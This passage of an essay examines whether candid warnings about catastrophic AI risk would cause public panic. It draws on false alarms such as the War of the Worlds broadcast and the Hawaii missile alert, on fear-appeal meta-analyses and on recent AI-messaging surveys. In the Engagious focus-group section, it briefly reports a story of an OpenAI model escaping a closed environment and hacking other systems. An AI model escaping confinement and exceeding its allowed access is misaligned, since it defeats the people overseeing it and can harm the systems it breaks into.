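The guests at the Supper Club could eventually see the smoke, but people who hear a warning on the radio or read it on a phone have only someone else's word for it. The same would be true of anyone who heard an AI executive say that the technology may kill everyone. Premise 2 therefore also needs testing on people who were told of a danger they could not see. False alarms are useful for this because any harm they do must come from the announcement.

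### The War of the Worlds broadcast

On the evening of October 30, 1938, CBS radio broadcast a dramatisation of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about an invasion from Mars. The director, Orson Welles, told much of the story through invented news bulletins and moved the Martian landing from southern England to New Jersey. CBS identified the programme as drama four times during the broadcast, but some listeners took it for news. Later headlines included "Radio Fake Scares Nation", as the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* recounts.

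The broadcast became the standard example of mass panic largely because of *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), a study by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. He had data from two surveys, one commissioned by CBS on the night of the broadcast and another carried out six weeks later by the American Institute of Public Opinion, a polling organisation. His team also interviewed 135 people in detail, and he filled the book with stories of their terror.

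Socolow's *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* argues that the panic was neither as widespread nor as serious as people have believed. The full article, reproduced in Serendip Studio's *Notes Towards Day 27*, describes how Cantril chose his interviewees. More than 100 of the 135 were known to have been upset by the broadcast. All of them came from New Jersey, and the interviewers had found them through their own enquiries. When Cantril tried to interview people whom newspapers had named as frightened, he had almost no success. His interviews may be a good record of how frightened listeners felt, but they can't be used to estimate how many listeners were frightened. According to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, the historian A. Brad Schwartz concluded that Cantril deliberately oversampled frightened people and ignored survey data from listeners who knew the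 play was fiction.

The 12 percent figure often cited in discussions of the broadcast is the share of respondents in the later poll who said they had heard the programme. Of these listeners, 28 percent believed the bulletins were real, and about 70 percent of those believers were frightened or disturbed.

Twelve percent of the population would have been almost 12 million people. Socolow considers this far too high, since fewer than four million had listened to Welles's programme the week before. After six weeks of publicity, some respondents may have claimed to have heard a broadcast they had only read about. The Library of Congress (2016) cites a telephone survey of 5,000 households on the evening itself, in which only about 2 percent were listening to the play. Cantril settled on an audience of six million, and the usual estimate of how many people were frightened follows from that:

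6,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1,200,000

The number therefore depends on a guess about the audience, and it counts people who reported a feeling. Later writers claimed that these people had acted on it. Time's *Radio*, a review of Cantril's book, described 1.2 million listeners who "ran for the exits", looked out for Martians or otherwise acted oddly. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, said at least a million people were "scared into some sort of action".

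Critics of the panic story have made mistakes too. Quarantelli writes that only 12 percent of the radio audience gave the broadcast any credence. He seems to have confused the share of poll respondents who listened with the share of listeners who believed it. In the poll, 28 percent of listeners believed the broadcast and about 20 percent were frightened, so fear was more common than he suggests.

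Quarantelli is more convincing about flight. He points out that the book took its accounts of people fleeing from newspapers, with almost no acknowledgement, so readers could easily think they came from the survey. Socolow found no deaths or suicides traceable to the broadcast and no rise in emergency-room visits. Callers jammed telephone lines in New York and a few other cities, many presumably to find out whether the news was true. *Life* magazine staged its famous photograph of a farmer waiting for the Martians with a gun. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate that, on a generous reading of the evidence, fewer than 50 Americans were frightened enough to run outside. Some of those may have been reacting to calls from worried relatives.

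The last estimate may be too low because it depends on recorded reactions, and someone who ran into the garden and came back feeling foolish may never have mentioned it. Cantril similarly argued that many people had been too ashamed to admit their fear in his survey. Fear was fairly common among listeners, but even if the true number who ran outside was a thousand times higher, that would be only 50,000 people, or about 4 percent of those Cantril thought were frightened.

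### The Barsebäck broadcast

In 1973, Swedish radio broadcast a fictitious news programme about a future accident at the Barsebäck nuclear power station in southern Sweden. In the story, radioactive clouds were drifting across the region. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later described large numbers of people fleeing.

Rosengren and his colleagues checked these reports by telephoning 1,089 people, chosen to represent the local population, and interviewing police and other authorities. They concluded that no panic flight had occurred. According to Quarantelli, fewer than 10 percent of the audience had believed the programme at all, fewer than 1 percent had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

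This is much stronger evidence than Cantril's, because the researchers used a representative sample and asked people what they had done. If none of 1,089 people fled, the share of the population that fled was probably below about 0.3 percent. A few people in a small town could still have fled, but the police would probably have noticed a large movement of traffic.

Barsebäck is still a weak test of premise 2, which concerns people who are very frightened. Even if everyone in the sample had heard the programme, only about 100 can have believed it, and some of them may have been only mildly worried. The survey mainly shows that most people don't believe an alarming broadcast. It also shows how wrong press reports of panic can be. Those reports would have been the only evidence if nobody had telephoned to check.

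### The missile alert in Hawaii

Many people believed the false alert that reached phones in Hawaii at 8:07 am on January 13, 2018. It warned that a ballistic missile was on its way, told people to take shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. An employee of the state's Emergency Management Agency sent it during an exercise, believing the attack was real. Officials announced the error on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

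The alert was plausible because North Korea had been testing missiles and threatening the United States, and Hawaii had begun monthly drills of its warning systems. People who believed the message had reason to think they might die within about 15 minutes.

MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) reported a "doomsday panic". Parents huddled in bathtubs with their children, students ran to university buildings, and drivers left their cars on a highway to shelter in a tunnel. Nearly all of this followed the alert's instructions. Abandoning the cars came closest to the definition of mass panic, since they could have blocked an ambulance, but sheltering in a tunnel is a sensible response to an incoming missile.

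Researchers studied the event in several ways. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, collected interviews that 207 people had given to news outlets and coded what they said. They counted 136 people, about two-thirds, as having taken some protective action. These were the most common responses, along with the number who did nothing:

| What people said they did | Number |
|---|---|
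| Tried to shelter in the building they were in | 43 |
| Called or texted others to alert them | 23 |
| Called or texted others to express their feelings | 22 |
| Packed emergency items | 17 |
| Gathered family members | 16 |
| Tried to leave a building to shelter elsewhere | 15 |
| Left an open space to find shelter | 12 |
| Took no action | 16 |

Fifty-one of the 207 respondents said they felt fearful, 21 panicked and 13 calm. Some saw other people crying or running. Eighteen did not know what to do. Gissing and Avci report no fighting or trampling, and judge that most respondents reacted appropriately.

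DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) questioned volunteers who lived on the islands and reported a somewhat different result in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*. According to the University of Georgia's summary of this work, *Don't panic*, most respondents did not seek shelter immediately. They looked for more information, watched what others were doing and checked the alert against news outlets and social media, behavior that disaster researchers call milling.

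The difference is partly due to the samples. Journalists prefer to interview people with dramatic stories, so someone who put his children in a storm drain or a bathtub is more likely to appear on the news than someone who spent ten minutes searching the internet. Gissing and Avci also counted messages to friends and family as protective action. They estimated that 64 of their respondents may not have tried to verify the alert, which suggests that milling was common but not universal. Neither sample represents the population of Hawaii, so the share of residents who took shelter is unknown.

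*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the official correction of the false missile alert and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. After the correction, many were angry about the mistake and how long it took to fix. Some wrote that they had not known how to shelter from a missile, and others asked how they could trust the next alert. The researchers selected tweets by their wording, so some may have come from people thousands of miles away.

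*Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, from the University of California, Irvine, describes a study by two of the university's psychologists, Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver. They analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. The anxiety that people expressed rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes while they waited for the missile, or about 9 percent over the 38-minute wait if the rate was constant. For some users, it stayed high for at least two days, although 35,000 people had shared tweets correcting the error.

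The measure misses anyone too frightened or too busy to tweet, so it probably understates the fear at its worst. It also can't distinguish fear of missiles from anxiety about a government that could make such a mistake. Still, the lasting anxiety is a real harm, and DeYoung and her colleagues also heard from people with lingering symptoms of traumatic stress. Someone who argues for silence can reasonably cite these findings as evidence of distress, but not of panic.

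Among the false alarms, Hawaii is the best test of premise 2 because many people were convinced that they were about to die. They cried, prayed, called their parents and hid. The alert was about as frightening as a warning can be, because it gave no explanation and people thought they had only a few minutes to live. An interview about the dangers of AI could probably not produce more immediate terror.

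### The evacuation around Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, is harder for critics of the argument from panic to explain, because many thousands of people did leave home. On March 28, 1979, one of the station's two reactors overheated and part of its core melted. Clarke writes that the utility's representatives, trying to "ease the level of panic and concern", did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was.

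Local people had heard reassurances before. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the company, Metropolitan Edison, had consistently said the plant was safe. The company had also issued weekly press releases that mentioned problems with the reactor, but local journalists often did not understand them and did not follow them up.

By March 30, officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might lead to a major release of radiation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors, and pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. Temple University estimates that about 144,000 people then left their homes, though the advice to leave could only have applied to a few thousand.

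Researchers use the term "shadow evacuation" when people leave even though the official advice did not cover them. Some of this was inevitable here, because young children cannot evacuate alone and parents who take one child away usually take the others too. But the families of young children living within 5 miles can account for only a small part of the 144,000 people who left.

The argument that this was panic is based on the size of the response. Dozens of people left for every one the governor had advised to leave, and the feared release of radiation never happened. A large evacuation can also do harm if people in little danger fill the roads that people in greater danger need.

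But a large evacuation is not in itself evidence of panic. Later in 1979, 215,000 residents had to leave Mississauga, near Toronto, after a train carrying dangerous chemicals derailed, and nobody would call that a mass panic merely because of the number. People panic when they act recklessly or selfishly, and the size of the Pennsylvania evacuation doesn't show whether they did.

The decision to leave also made sense given what people knew. The company had told a family living seven miles away that there was little to worry about, and then the governor had said that small children a few miles down the road should leave. The family could not measure radiation themselves. Officials were not much calmer, since they were privately considering whether to evacuate almost a third of a million people. For many families, leaving meant a few days with relatives, while staying might have meant a serious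 dose of radiation. If a family cared a thousand times more about avoiding that dose than about avoiding the trip, any chance of it above one in a thousand justified leaving.

Distrust may explain why so many people went beyond the official advice. The President's Commission supports part of this explanation. It found that the quality of information in a nuclear accident affects people's ability to respond, their mental health and their willingness to accept guidance from officials. People who suspect that a company is minimising a danger have reason to take more precautions than it advises.

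The case does not prove that concealment caused the shadow evacuation, though, because there is no matching accident with a more candid company to compare it with. The departures counted by Temple University followed the governor's advice, and a defender of silence could argue, probably correctly, that fewer people would have left if he had said nothing. Many people might also have left even after a full and honest account on the first day, because a damaged nuclear reactor is frightening.

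The accident's main health effect was distress, which was short-lived for most people. It was highest among adults who lived within 5 miles or had preschool children. These people had the most reason to worry, which suggests that fear roughly followed the apparent danger.

Three Mile Island therefore gives little support to premise 2, but it also weakens the more optimistic view that people will do exactly what a careful warning tells them. If an official advises a few thousand people to leave, far more may go, particularly if somebody else has already misled the public.

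### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Such a strong response is unusual. National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews research on public warnings from the 1970s onwards. Researchers in this field commonly break the response down into steps, although people can go through them in a different order or return to an earlier one:

1. **Hearing.** The warning has to reach people in a form that they understand. Some people in Hawaii never received the alert, and others heard of it only from a relative.
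2. **Believing.** People decide whether the warning is true, partly by asking whether it fits what they already know. Thirty-six of the people in Gissing and Avci's sample said they had trusted the alert because of the tension with North Korea.
3. **Personalising.** People decide whether the danger applies to them. A resident can believe that a river will flood and still think that the water will stop at the next street.
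4. **Milling.** People check the warning with others and look for more information. In Hawaii, some listened for sirens, and a few concluded from the silence that the alert was false.
5. **Acting.** People do something to protect themselves, provided they know of something to do and think it will work.

A warning can fail at any of these steps, and the losses compound. In an invented example, 80 percent of people hear a warning, 80 percent of those believe it, 80 percent of the believers think it applies to them, and 80 percent of those act. Only 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, of the population acts, so a warning that does reasonably well at every step can still fail to get most people to act. Milling delays action even when it leads to the right decision.

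This is why people usually respond too little to warnings. They carry on as normal unless something interrupts them, and most have experienced more false alarms than disasters. Anyone who doubts the warning, thinks it concerns somebody else or waits for a neighbour to move first will stay put. A person has to pass through all the steps to overreact, and by then they have usually spoken to several other people.

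Quarantelli cautions against replacing one myth with another, and rejects the idea that severe warnings paralyse people. He reports that people who receive a credible warning generally seek safety and act sensibly. This is compatible with a weak response to warnings overall, because people who ignored a warning may not have believed it.

The sequence also explains some of researchers' advice to officials. Murthy and colleagues recommend that alerts include clear instructions, which help at the last step. DeYoung recommends sending a warning through several channels, because people want more than one sign that it is true. If people can't check a warning through official sources, they will use whatever they can find, including rumours.

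Officials also worry that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning, but according to DeYoung, the wider research suggests that this generally doesn't happen. One person did tell MPR News that they "would have to think twice" before acting on another alert. DeYoung's own respondents were more inclined to trust future tsunami warnings than future missile warnings, which suggests that the loss of trust can be limited to one type of threat.

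The most worrying responses in Hawaii came from people who thought nothing would help. Of the 16 people in Gissing and Avci's sample who took no action, seven said there was nothing to be done. They had heard the warning, but hopelessness seems to have kept them from acting. Experiments on frightening messages can test this effect more directly.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The warnings above concerned dangers that were minutes or days away, but space agencies have also had to warn people about one that was years away. In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres across and large enough to devastate a city. Their first calculations gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032.

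NASA and the European Space Agency published the asteroid's impact probability and kept revising it in public. It passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, the highest NASA had ever given for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week, new observations had reduced it to well below 0.01 percent.

The probability of an impact kept rising mostly because measurements improved, although a rising probability sounds like a growing danger. Astronomers can predict only that an asteroid will be somewhere in a long, narrow region in eight years. If the Earth takes up a hundredth of that region, the chance of an impact is about 1 percent. When new observations halve the region and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles. Usually, further observations narrow the region until the Earth is outside it, and the probability falls to almost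 zero. The agencies knew that this was the most likely outcome, and they could have avoided several weeks of alarming headlines by keeping quiet until the probability fell.

There are no well-known reports of people fleeing, hoarding food or harming anyone because of the asteroid. This is some evidence that an official body can publish a rising probability of disaster without causing panic, but it is weak evidence because the announcement gave people little reason to be terrified. Even when the estimated risk peaked, the asteroid had a 97 percent chance of missing, the possible impact was almost eight years away, and most of the world was outside the area at risk. The agencies could also tell people that more observations were coming. No published study appears to have measured how the public behaved, so it is unknown how many people were frightened or had even heard of the asteroid.

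## What experiments show about frightening messages

Some people in Hawaii took no action because they thought nothing could save them, which is roughly what psychologists would have predicted. Since the 1950s, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Typically, they assign volunteers at random to read a frightening message, a milder one or none, and compare the groups. Random assignment, which studies of real disasters can't use, makes a difference between the groups good evidence that the message caused it.

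### Threat and efficacy

*Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions to frightening messages that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. Some people stopped paying attention, some became hostile to the person giving the message, and some forgot it or played down the danger. Such early findings led to the theory that fear persuades people only up to a point, beyond which a message is too frightening to think about.

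Later theories added efficacy, the belief that a protective action works and that one is able to take it. The best known is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to this model, people who hear a warning make two judgements:

- **Threat:** how bad the outcome would be, and how likely it is to happen to them.
- **Efficacy:** whether the recommended action would prevent the outcome, and whether they could manage to do it.

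If the threat seems small, people ignore the message. If both threat and efficacy seem high, they try to control the danger by following the advice. If the threat seems high but efficacy seems low, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or getting angry with the speaker.

Suppose a woman who has smoked for 20 years and has tried twice to quit sees an advertisement saying that smoking kills about half of long-term smokers. If the advertisement ends there, she may feel frightened and trapped, and comfort herself with the thought of an uncle who smoked until he was 90. If it also says that nicotine patches and counselling greatly improve the chances of quitting, and gives the number of a free helpline, she has something to try in response to the same threat.

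The communication researchers Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella tested antismoking advertisements on smokers in 2009. The more threatening advertisements had a large effect on smokers' intentions to quit when they made quitting seem achievable, but had no more effect than milder ones when they did little to suggest that quitting was possible.

### The largest meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. The largest on this subject is by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, who found 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They expressed each result as a standardised difference:

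*d* = (average of frightened group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

A positive *d* means the frightening message moved people in the direction it recommended. The average effect was a modest 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

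Frightening messages worked on average even without a statement about efficacy, but only about half as well as those with one (average effects of 0.21 and 0.43). Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for cases where frightening messages backfire, and found none among the many kinds of message, audience and behaviour they compared. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones.

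Frightening messages did not backfire on average, but in one experiment in the data, on 112 people, the message reduced intention to follow the advice by 0.65 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. The results also varied much more between samples than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to a particular message's effect.

The comparison between 0.43 and 0.21 also has a weakness, because it is mostly between different experiments, which may have differed in topic or audience too. Experiments that varied both threat and efficacy avoid this problem. Besides Wong and Cappella's, the data include those by Smerecnik and Ruiter, Smalec and Klingle, Sturges and Rogers, and Wurtele and Maddux. The table gives the effect of a more frightening message at each level of efficacy.

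| Experiment | People in each comparison | Effect with low efficacy | Effect with high efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Cappella (2009) | 277 and 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) | 30 and 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Smalec and Klingle (2000) | 22 and 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Sturges and Rogers (1996), adults | 31 and 38 | −0.34 | 0.27 |
| Sturges and Rogers (1996), teenagers | 23 and 22 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
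| Wurtele and Maddux (1987) | 40 and 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In all but the last of these experiments, the frightening message worked better when efficacy was high, and when efficacy was low its effect was close to zero or negative. The groups with negative results were so small that none of those results is clearly different from zero. Wurtele and Maddux, who tried to persuade women to exercise, found a large effect even without any statement about efficacy, perhaps because the women already knew how to exercise.

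### Why researchers still disagree

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not what they thought or intended. Six studies qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and a message about efficacy helped only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

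There are only six studies, but they measure behaviour, the outcome that matters most, and the strict criteria remove much of the doubt about what caused the results. The two meta-analyses also conflict less than they seem to. A message without an efficacy statement can still reach people who already believe they can act, as most smokers know they could stop smoking. The effect of 0.21 that Tannenbaum's team found for such messages therefore comes partly from people like these. Few members of the public already know what they could do about catastrophic AI risk, so a warning that names no action may have a smaller effect than 0.21.

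Witte and Allen's earlier *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) also covered defensive reactions. Strong fear appeals with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong ones with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness. Tannenbaum's team measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour but not avoidance or denial, so their failure to find a backfire does not rule out those reactions.

The dispute continued after 2015. A critical article by Kok and colleagues in 2018 drew at least seven published replies, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

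More recent work has mostly added evidence about attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally made people more inclined to look for information, talk about vaccination and say they would get vaccinated. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

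None of these experiments measured mass panic. About four-fifths of Tannenbaum's samples concerned health, and more than half consisted of university students. An experimenter might frighten students about skin cancer, then ask whether they intend to use sunscreen. The messages raised fear by about one standard deviation in the 71 samples that measured it. But someone answering a questionnaire alone has little opportunity to behave recklessly, so the lack of reported panic is only weak evidence against premise 2.

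The research casts doubt on the assumption that fear leads directly to a particular kind of behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (2013), a meta-analysis on road safety, cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who argued that fear mainly affects thinking. In their view, an observer who knows that people are afraid still cannot tell "whether people will sell their stocks, listen to the weather report, or start running".

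### Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers have only recently begun to test messages about catastrophic AI risk. The largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, as critics often argue. If it does, frank warnings would have a drawback even when they cause no panic.

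Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

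Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is some evidence of distraction. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect. Every group in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

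This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers worry less about other problems. But people can worry about many things at once, while newspapers have limited space and governments have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding and regulators' attention.

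The experiments also bear on premise 1, that frank statements would greatly frighten many people. The change they found, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, is small. Five headlines on a screen are a weak substitute for the head of an AI company saying on television that the technology may kill the viewers' children, but headlines like these are what most people would see the next day.

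Other studies suggest that some messages affect people more than others:

- In March 2024 political scientists told some Americans that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, and told others 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the people given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed.
- *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM)* (2026) tested a short article about social networks on which AI agents talk to each other without people. The 170 participants read either this or an article about more ordinary uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat, mainly if they used AI heavily, and the results for anxiety were similar.
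- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a lecture at Harvard University. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and they became more likely to agree that the risk should be a global priority.

The Harvard study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend. But these people already thought a catastrophe was about as likely as not, and they spent the evening listening to a lecture and filling in questionnaires. People can evidently hold such a belief and still behave normally, at least if they have had time to get used to it.

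The study of AI-only social networks is unusual because it measured anxiety. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a frank warning from an AI executive makes people feel hopeless, or how long any distress lasts. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), a psychiatric review, suggests that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen existential fears, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

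### Whether extinction messages move people to act

Some campaigners for stricter AI rules worry that talk of extinction has too little effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The first reason draws on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and self-esteem. On this view, a message such as "everyone dies" attracts attention but then makes most people dismiss it.

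In October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages it had written, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random and asking which would make people most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked the theme fourth out of six.

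This method measures relative preference, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages made people eager to write to Congress. The survey shows that Americans find jobs and children more compelling than extinction, but a message about extinction could still have an effect. The survey also relies on people's predictions of what would move them.

The ranking also does not show that fear of death is the reason. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this mechanism in the case of AI. Tannenbaum's team tested three predictions from terror management theory on 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and the data supported none of them. Some of the campaigners' own findings are also hard to reconcile with that explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both are about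 mass death. Participants in focus groups repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and online searches about AI and suicide were far more common than those about AI and extinction. People seem willing to think about death when they can picture the victims. The unfamiliarity of the danger is therefore a better explanation.

A British trial in March 2026 had a similar result. The Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the research group Social Change Lab measured 3,467 adults' willingness to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction was the least mobilising, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also reports that about 300 people attended the largest protest yet held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Both results are far from what one would expect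 if the argument from panic were right, though neither willingness in a survey nor attendance at one march is a good measure of what people would do after a warning from inside the industry.

If talk of extinction leaves most people unmoved, premise 1 is weak and panic is unlikely. But an executive's frank warning may then also do less good, because few people will press their governments to act.

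The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script argued that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

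For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from a closed environment and hacked other systems. This was much more persuasive. Many participants had never heard of the incident and were horrified. They compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, then discussed regulation. Engagious gives no sample size or scores and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The results still suggest that a frank executive will alarm people more by describing something that has happened than by giving a probability.

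### Giving people something to do

Premise 4 includes the claim that no way of warning would prevent a panic while doing less harm than silence. Research on efficacy suggests a possible exception, which is to tell people what they can do as well as what to fear. There is reasonable evidence that naming a useful action increases the good a warning does (*B*). It is less certain that it also reduces the expected harm of a panic (*pH*), because nobody has measured panic in these experiments. The theory predicts less denial and avoidance, which are different problems from panic.

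Catastrophic AI risk is a difficult case for this approach. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk, but a voter who writes to a politician has almost no effect on whether AI kills everyone. Such actions make sense only if many people take them, so a warning has to persuade each listener that others will act too. These actions do have the advantage of being quick. Signing a petition takes a minute, and Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for actions people need to take only once as for those they must repeat.

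Executives can also say what tests their company runs, which laws they would support and under what conditions they would stop. In the Engagious groups, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. But an executive who thinks a proposed law would achieve little can't honestly calm people by presenting it as the solution.

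The risk communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard give more detailed advice in *Fear of Fear* (2003), which they wrote for officials preparing for terrorism and epidemics. They argue that people can bear much more fear than officials assume, and that a warning should help them bear it. Their recommendations include:

- giving people things to do and choices to make, because both make fear easier to tolerate;
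- being candid, because people become more frightened when their leaders seem to be misleading them;
- treating the public's fear as legitimate, and never as something shameful;
- admitting one's own fear while showing that one can cope with it.

Sandman and Lanard's list is practitioners' judgement, based on their experience of advising governments, and they did not test it in an experiment. Research on efficacy supports their advice to give people things to do. There is less support for their claim that trying to frighten people who are already very frightened can backfire. Tannenbaum's team later found no harm from highly frightening messages compared with moderate ones, but that comparison did not separate people by how afraid they were beforehand, so it isn't a direct test of the claim.

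Sandman and Lanard's best example is Jeff Engel, the state epidemiologist of North Carolina. In June 2003, after the state confirmed its first case of the new disease SARS, a reporter asked him whether the news coverage might cause hysteria. Engel replied that fear was appropriate, for him as a doctor and for everyone else, and that the task was to turn it into "positive energy". Two months later he said much the same about eastern equine encephalitis, a rare but often fatal disease spread by mosquitoes, and urged people to take precautions. The local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent, so later customers could not buy it there. Sandman and Lanard call this preparedness, and buying repellent was a sensible response to a dangerous mosquito.

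## Why officials expect panic

Jeff Engel was willing to call fear appropriate, which was unusual among the officials Sandman and Lanard dealt with. Most wanted to inform the public without frightening anybody, and many assumed that fear easily turns into panic. Consultants mostly hear from officials who have a problem, though, so these officials may not be representative. Surveys of emergency workers show more mixed views.

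### What emergency workers believe

*Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) reports the most detailed survey, of 448 people in Britain: 115 police officers, 120 football stewards, 46 civilian safety professionals (mostly emergency planners and event safety managers), 89 members of the public and 78 students. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The table gives each group's average.

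| Statement | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Crowds exaggerate the threat | 4.35 | 4.33 | 5.08 | 5.27 | 4.77 |
| Emotion and instinct overcome reason | 4.58 | 4.52 | 5.16 | 5.28 | 4.76 |
| Crowds are prone to contagion, such as false rumours | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
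| People in crowds act selfishly | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.01 | 4.39 | 3.48 |
| The authorities are immune to panic | 4.65 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.25 | 4.56 |
| Social order breaks down | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
| Survivors wait helplessly for rescue | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |

The British police and safety professionals were neutral on the general statement that crowds panic, while the public, the students and the stewards agreed with it. On this question, the specialists were closer to the research than the public was, so the common complaint that officials overestimate panic needs qualifying.

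However, both specialist groups still agreed that emotion overcomes reason in a crowd and that false rumours spread easily, which is much of what people mean by panic. The police agreed that crowds exaggerate danger, but also that people underestimate it. The safety professionals' average rating was neutral, but their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.66 points, so some of them probably expected panic quite firmly while others rejected the idea.

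The stewards believed most firmly that crowds panic. They typically work part-time and have no professional qualifications in safety, but a steward may have to tell a stand full of spectators to leave.

People who believed in panic were more sympathetic to secrecy. The belief accounted for 19 percent of the variation in support for restricting information, a correlation of about 0.43. Yet every group rejected restriction on average, the police most strongly, so much of the correlation may come from differences between firm and mild opponents of secrecy. The survey also can't show which view came first, because someone who already prefers secrecy could adopt the idea of panic to justify it. Drury and colleagues add that a questionnaire can't show whether people use these beliefs in a real emergency.

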